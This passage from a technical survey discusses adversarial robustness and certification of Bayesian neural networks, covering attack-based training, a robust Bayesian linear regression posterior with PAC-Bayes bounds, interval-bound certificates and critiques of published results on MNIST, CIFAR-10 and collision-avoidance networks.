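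In the experiments, the random attacker took several forms, including a mixture of standard attacks with varying settings and a neural network that learned to produce attacks. Another defence works at prediction time, without changing training. It averages the predictions for the training inputs, weighting each by the probability that an attacker would have turned that training input into the input just received. This requires keeping the whole training set.

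The next table shows accuracy on MNIST after 50 steps of PGD, and root-mean-square error on two regression datasets after 25 steps attacking the prediction and 25 attacking the uncertainty. The attacks could move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most 2.

| Defence | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Wine quality, clean | Wine, attacked | Energy use, clean | Energy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
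| None | 96% | 6% | 0.75 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 9.73 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 0.76 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 8.59 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.74 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 4.69 |
| Learned attacks | 96% | 60% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 5.91 |
| Inferring the clean input | 89% | 81% | 1.11 | 1.08 | 2.96 | 3.17 |

The random attackers clearly helped, but the adversarial training in the table used only one-step attacks, so it is a weak baseline against 50 steps of PGD. Just adding Gaussian noise to those attacks raised accuracy on attacked digits from 14% to 67%. Every network in the study was Bayesian, so the results don't show whether a standard network would have gained as much from the same training.

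### A robust posterior for linear regression

For a linear model, the worst attack has an exact formula, so there is no need for PGD. Let $r = y - w^\top x$ be the error on a clean input. An attacker who moves $x$ by a Euclidean distance of at most $\delta$ can shift the prediction by at most $\delta \lVert w \rVert$, by moving along $w$ or against it. The best choice is the direction that increases the existing error, which gives

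$$\max_{\lVert \eta \rVert_2 \le \delta} \big(y - w^\top (x + \eta)\big)^2 = \big(|r| + \delta \lVert w \rVert\big)^2.$$

If the clean error is 1, the weights have length 2 and $\delta = 0.5$, the squared error rises from 1 to 4.

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* puts this worst-case error in place of the usual one in the Gaussian likelihood with noise variance $\sigma^2$:

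$$q_\delta(w) \;\propto\; p(w)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(|r_i| + \delta \lVert w \rVert\big)^2\Big).$$

Multiplying out the square shows what has changed:

$$\sum_i r_i^2 \;+\; 2\delta \lVert w \rVert \sum_i |r_i| \;+\; n\,\delta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error, and the other two penalise large weights. The last term has the same effect as an extra Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2 / n\delta^2$. This penalty grows with $n$, so unlike an ordinary prior, it keeps its influence as data accumulate. A non-Bayesian regression trained on the worst-case error would have the same penalties.

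With $\delta = 0.1$, the robust posterior lowered the worst-case loss on all seven datasets tested. The largest reduction was from 1.254 to 1.218, on the abalone data, and on several datasets the reduction was smaller than the standard deviation across five runs. The loss on clean data rose slightly on five of the seven. The experiment did not include a network with one fixed setting of the weights trained on the same worst-case loss, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from the penalty and how much from the posterior.

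The certificates in the title are PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the loss on new data in terms of the loss on the training data. In outline,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q_\delta}[R_\delta(w)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q_\delta}[r_\delta(w)] \;+\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q_\delta \,\Vert\, p) + \log(1/\beta)}{n} \;+\; C,$$

where $R_\delta$ is the expected worst-case loss on new data, $r_\delta$ the average worst-case loss on the training data, and $C$ a constant that reflects how variable the loss is. The bound fails for at most a share $\beta$ of possible training sets.

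This guarantee covers the average over new inputs and draws of the weights, not any single prediction, and it assumes that the data follow a linear model with Gaussian noise. The constant $C$ does not shrink as $n$ grows, so the bound stays above the true loss however much data there is. The bound also depends on the length of the true weight vector, which nobody knows in practice. The prior must be narrow too, and narrower still for a larger attack radius.

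The paper describes these as the first rigorous PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial robustness, but *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had already derived some for classifiers that combine the votes of many models.

### Two quantities to certify

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change to a particular input within a given radius makes the output wrong. If the proof fails, the network may still be robust at that input, because the calculations are conservative. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

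For a Bayesian network, one can certify two different things. The first is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe, meaning that it classifies every input $x'$ within the radius correctly:

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big(f_w(x') \text{ is correct for every } x' \text{ within the radius}\big).$$

The other is the lowest value that the averaged prediction gives to the correct class anywhere within the radius:

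$$\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big].$$

If this stays above 50%, no attack within the radius can change the predicted label.

Neither quantity determines the other. Suppose each of ten draws gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 everywhere except at one point, where it gives 0.1, and this point is different for each draw. No draw is safe, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero, yet the averaged prediction never falls below 0.82. Now suppose six of ten draws always give the correct class at least 0.55, but one attack lowers those six to 0.55 and the other four to 0.05. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 60%, but the averaged prediction falls to 0.35, which is wrong if there are two classes. Robust accuracy depends on the averaged prediction, so only the second kind of certificate applies to it directly.

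*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates the probability of safety by sampling networks, to within a chosen margin of error and at a chosen confidence level. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) instead calculates bounds that hold with certainty for the whole posterior.

### The method, step by step

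1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior and put a box around it, in which every weight may vary by, say, 2.5 posterior standard deviations.
2. Find a range that contains each unit's value for every input within the radius and every weight setting in the box. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input between −0.1 and 0.3, their product lies between −0.06 and 0.18. Add up these ranges, apply the activation function to both ends and move on to the next layer.
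3. If the correct class wins throughout the resulting range of outputs, the box is safe.
4. Repeat this for more draws and add up the posterior probability of the safe boxes, counting any overlap only once. The sum is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

Step 2 is called interval bound propagation. It treats the worst cases of all units as if they could occur together, so the ranges become wider with each layer. A variant that carries linear functions instead of ranges from layer to layer usually gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. Boxes in which every network fails give an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ in the same way.

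For the averaged prediction, there is no need to sort boxes into safe and unsafe. With boxes $J_1, J_2, \dots$ that do not overlap, the lower bound is

$$\sum_i P(J_i)\; \min_{x',\; w \in J_i} p(y \mid x', w).$$

Any part of the posterior outside the boxes counts as zero.

HMC represents the posterior by a finite set of draws, so each box can shrink to a single draw, with equal probability for each. The certificate then covers the average of the stored draws, even if they represent the true posterior poorly.

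### Published certificates

The table lists the main results that Wicker and colleagues report for variational networks.

| Task | Network | Radius | Result | Time per bound or image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | One hidden layer of 125 units | 0.016 to 0.05, depending on the input | 74.0% of 1.8 million input regions safe, 20.6% unsafe | 0.5 seconds |
| MNIST | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.075 | Lower bound for the correct class above 50% on average | 25 seconds |
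| Two kinds of traffic sign | Convolutional, 471,000 weights | 2/255, or 0.008 | 53.8% of 250 images certified correct | 34 seconds |

In the first row, "safe" means that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is above 98%, and "unsafe" that it is below 5%. Computing all 3.6 million bounds took 61 hours on parallel hardware. The MNIST and traffic-sign networks had robust training. This lowered the traffic-sign network's accuracy on clean images from 98% to 72%, but without it the method could not certify any of those images.

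The published variational bounds appear to be too high, because a box in many dimensions contains very little of the posterior. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) gives the example of a network with 1,000 independent weights. A box that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.7% of each weight's distribution, but less than 8% of the joint distribution. The collision networks have about 5,000 weights, and Wicker and colleagues used five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations. By their own formula, the five boxes together can hold at most about $10^{-26}$ of the posterior, far too little for a lower bound of 98%. The discrepancy is much larger for the MNIST network, which has about 100,000 weights. The HMC bounds don't have this problem, since their boxes are single points.

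Batten and colleagues found an error in the code of a 2020 paper that introduced an earlier version of the method. For each weight, the code calculated the fraction of the distribution that the boxes covered together, then multiplied the fractions for all the weights. Suppose there are two weights, and one box contains the lower half of both distributions while another contains the upper half of both. Each box holds a quarter of the posterior, so the correct total is one half. The faulty code returns 1, because together the boxes cover each weight's whole distribution.

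After correcting this error, Batten and colleagues improved the method. They start with a small box and enlarge it until the safety check fails, extending it farther in directions where the network's gradient suggests that changing the weights is harmless. On one image, using the gradient this way raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. Given the same draws, growing boxes never do worse than fixed ones. The table gives the average lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, with the same number of bound calculations for both methods.

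| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, radius 0.05 | Certified radius | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 128 | 96% | 40% | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 512 | 94% | 36% | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | 96% | 70% | 0.01 | 58.6% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 150 | 92% | 54% | 0.001 | 49.8% | 56.4% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 68% | 0% | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
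| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 72% | 2% | 0 | 22.0% | 35.6% |

The CIFAR-10 row uses a radius of zero, which allows no attack, so it doesn't measure robustness. Even then, the method can prove only half of the network's ordinary accuracy, although just the last three layers have a distribution over their weights. Batten and colleagues give only relative run times, with the gradient calculations adding at most 3.3%.

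Six of the eight MNIST networks in the study were also close to deterministic. These six came from the 2020 work, and their weights had posterior standard deviations of about 0.00001, so nearly all draws from the posterior behave alike. In one of them, the certified probability of safety was either above 99.9% or below 0.1% for 89.1% of the correctly classified digits. The other two networks, with 50 and 150 units per layer, had broader posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.001.

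Batten and colleagues mention two other approaches. One, from 2021, uses exact optimisation but can handle only small networks. The other, published by Adams and others in 2023, uses dynamic programming to bound the averaged prediction. *When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification, concludes that the methods for Bayesian networks do not scale beyond small networks. Work has continued since, for example in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024). The basic difficulty is that networks with more weights need larger boxes to capture the same share of the posterior, and both larger boxes and deeper networks loosen the bounds on the output.

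### Do certificates favour Bayesian networks?

The most direct comparison is in Wicker's thesis, where a network trained on MNIST by a form of variational inference had clearly larger certified radii than the same network with ordinary training. This is some evidence of an advantage for variational inference, but the larger radii may come from smaller weights. Small weights tend to make certification easier because they limit how far an attack can shift a unit's output, and a prior shrinks weights just as a weight penalty does. A fair comparison would require a matching penalty on the standard network. It would also require attacking both networks, because a larger certified radius can simply mean that a network is easier to analyse.

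Wicker and colleagues also found that the lower bounds were higher for HMC than for variational inference on the collision task, and took this as support for earlier reports that HMC is more robust. But the width of the boxes and the exclusion of the posterior outside them reduce only the variational bounds, so HMC could score higher even if the networks were equally robust.

The thesis has stronger evidence for robust training. Trained with a likelihood that accounts for attacks, Bayesian networks reached a certified accuracy of up to 75% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. Training against the interval bounds roughly doubled the average certified radius compared with either ordinary training or training on PGD examples. When Wicker removed most of the training images of one digit, certified robustness for that digit depended strongly on how many remained. With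 592 images, a tenth of the usual number, he could still certify 71.5% of the test images. He did not repeat the experiment with standard networks.

The attacks described earlier used radii of 0.1 to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The best certificates after robust training reach 0.1 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Without robust training, the corrected MNIST certificates extend only to 0.025, so they don't contradict the near-total failure of similar networks at 0.3. There is often a wide gap between the largest certified radius and the smallest radius at which attacks are known to succeed, and robustness within it is unknown. For the network with two layers of 50 units, for example, the proofs cover a radius of 0.01, and PGD at 0.05 still left 70% of the digits correctly classified. Stronger attacks or better proofs might narrow the gap.
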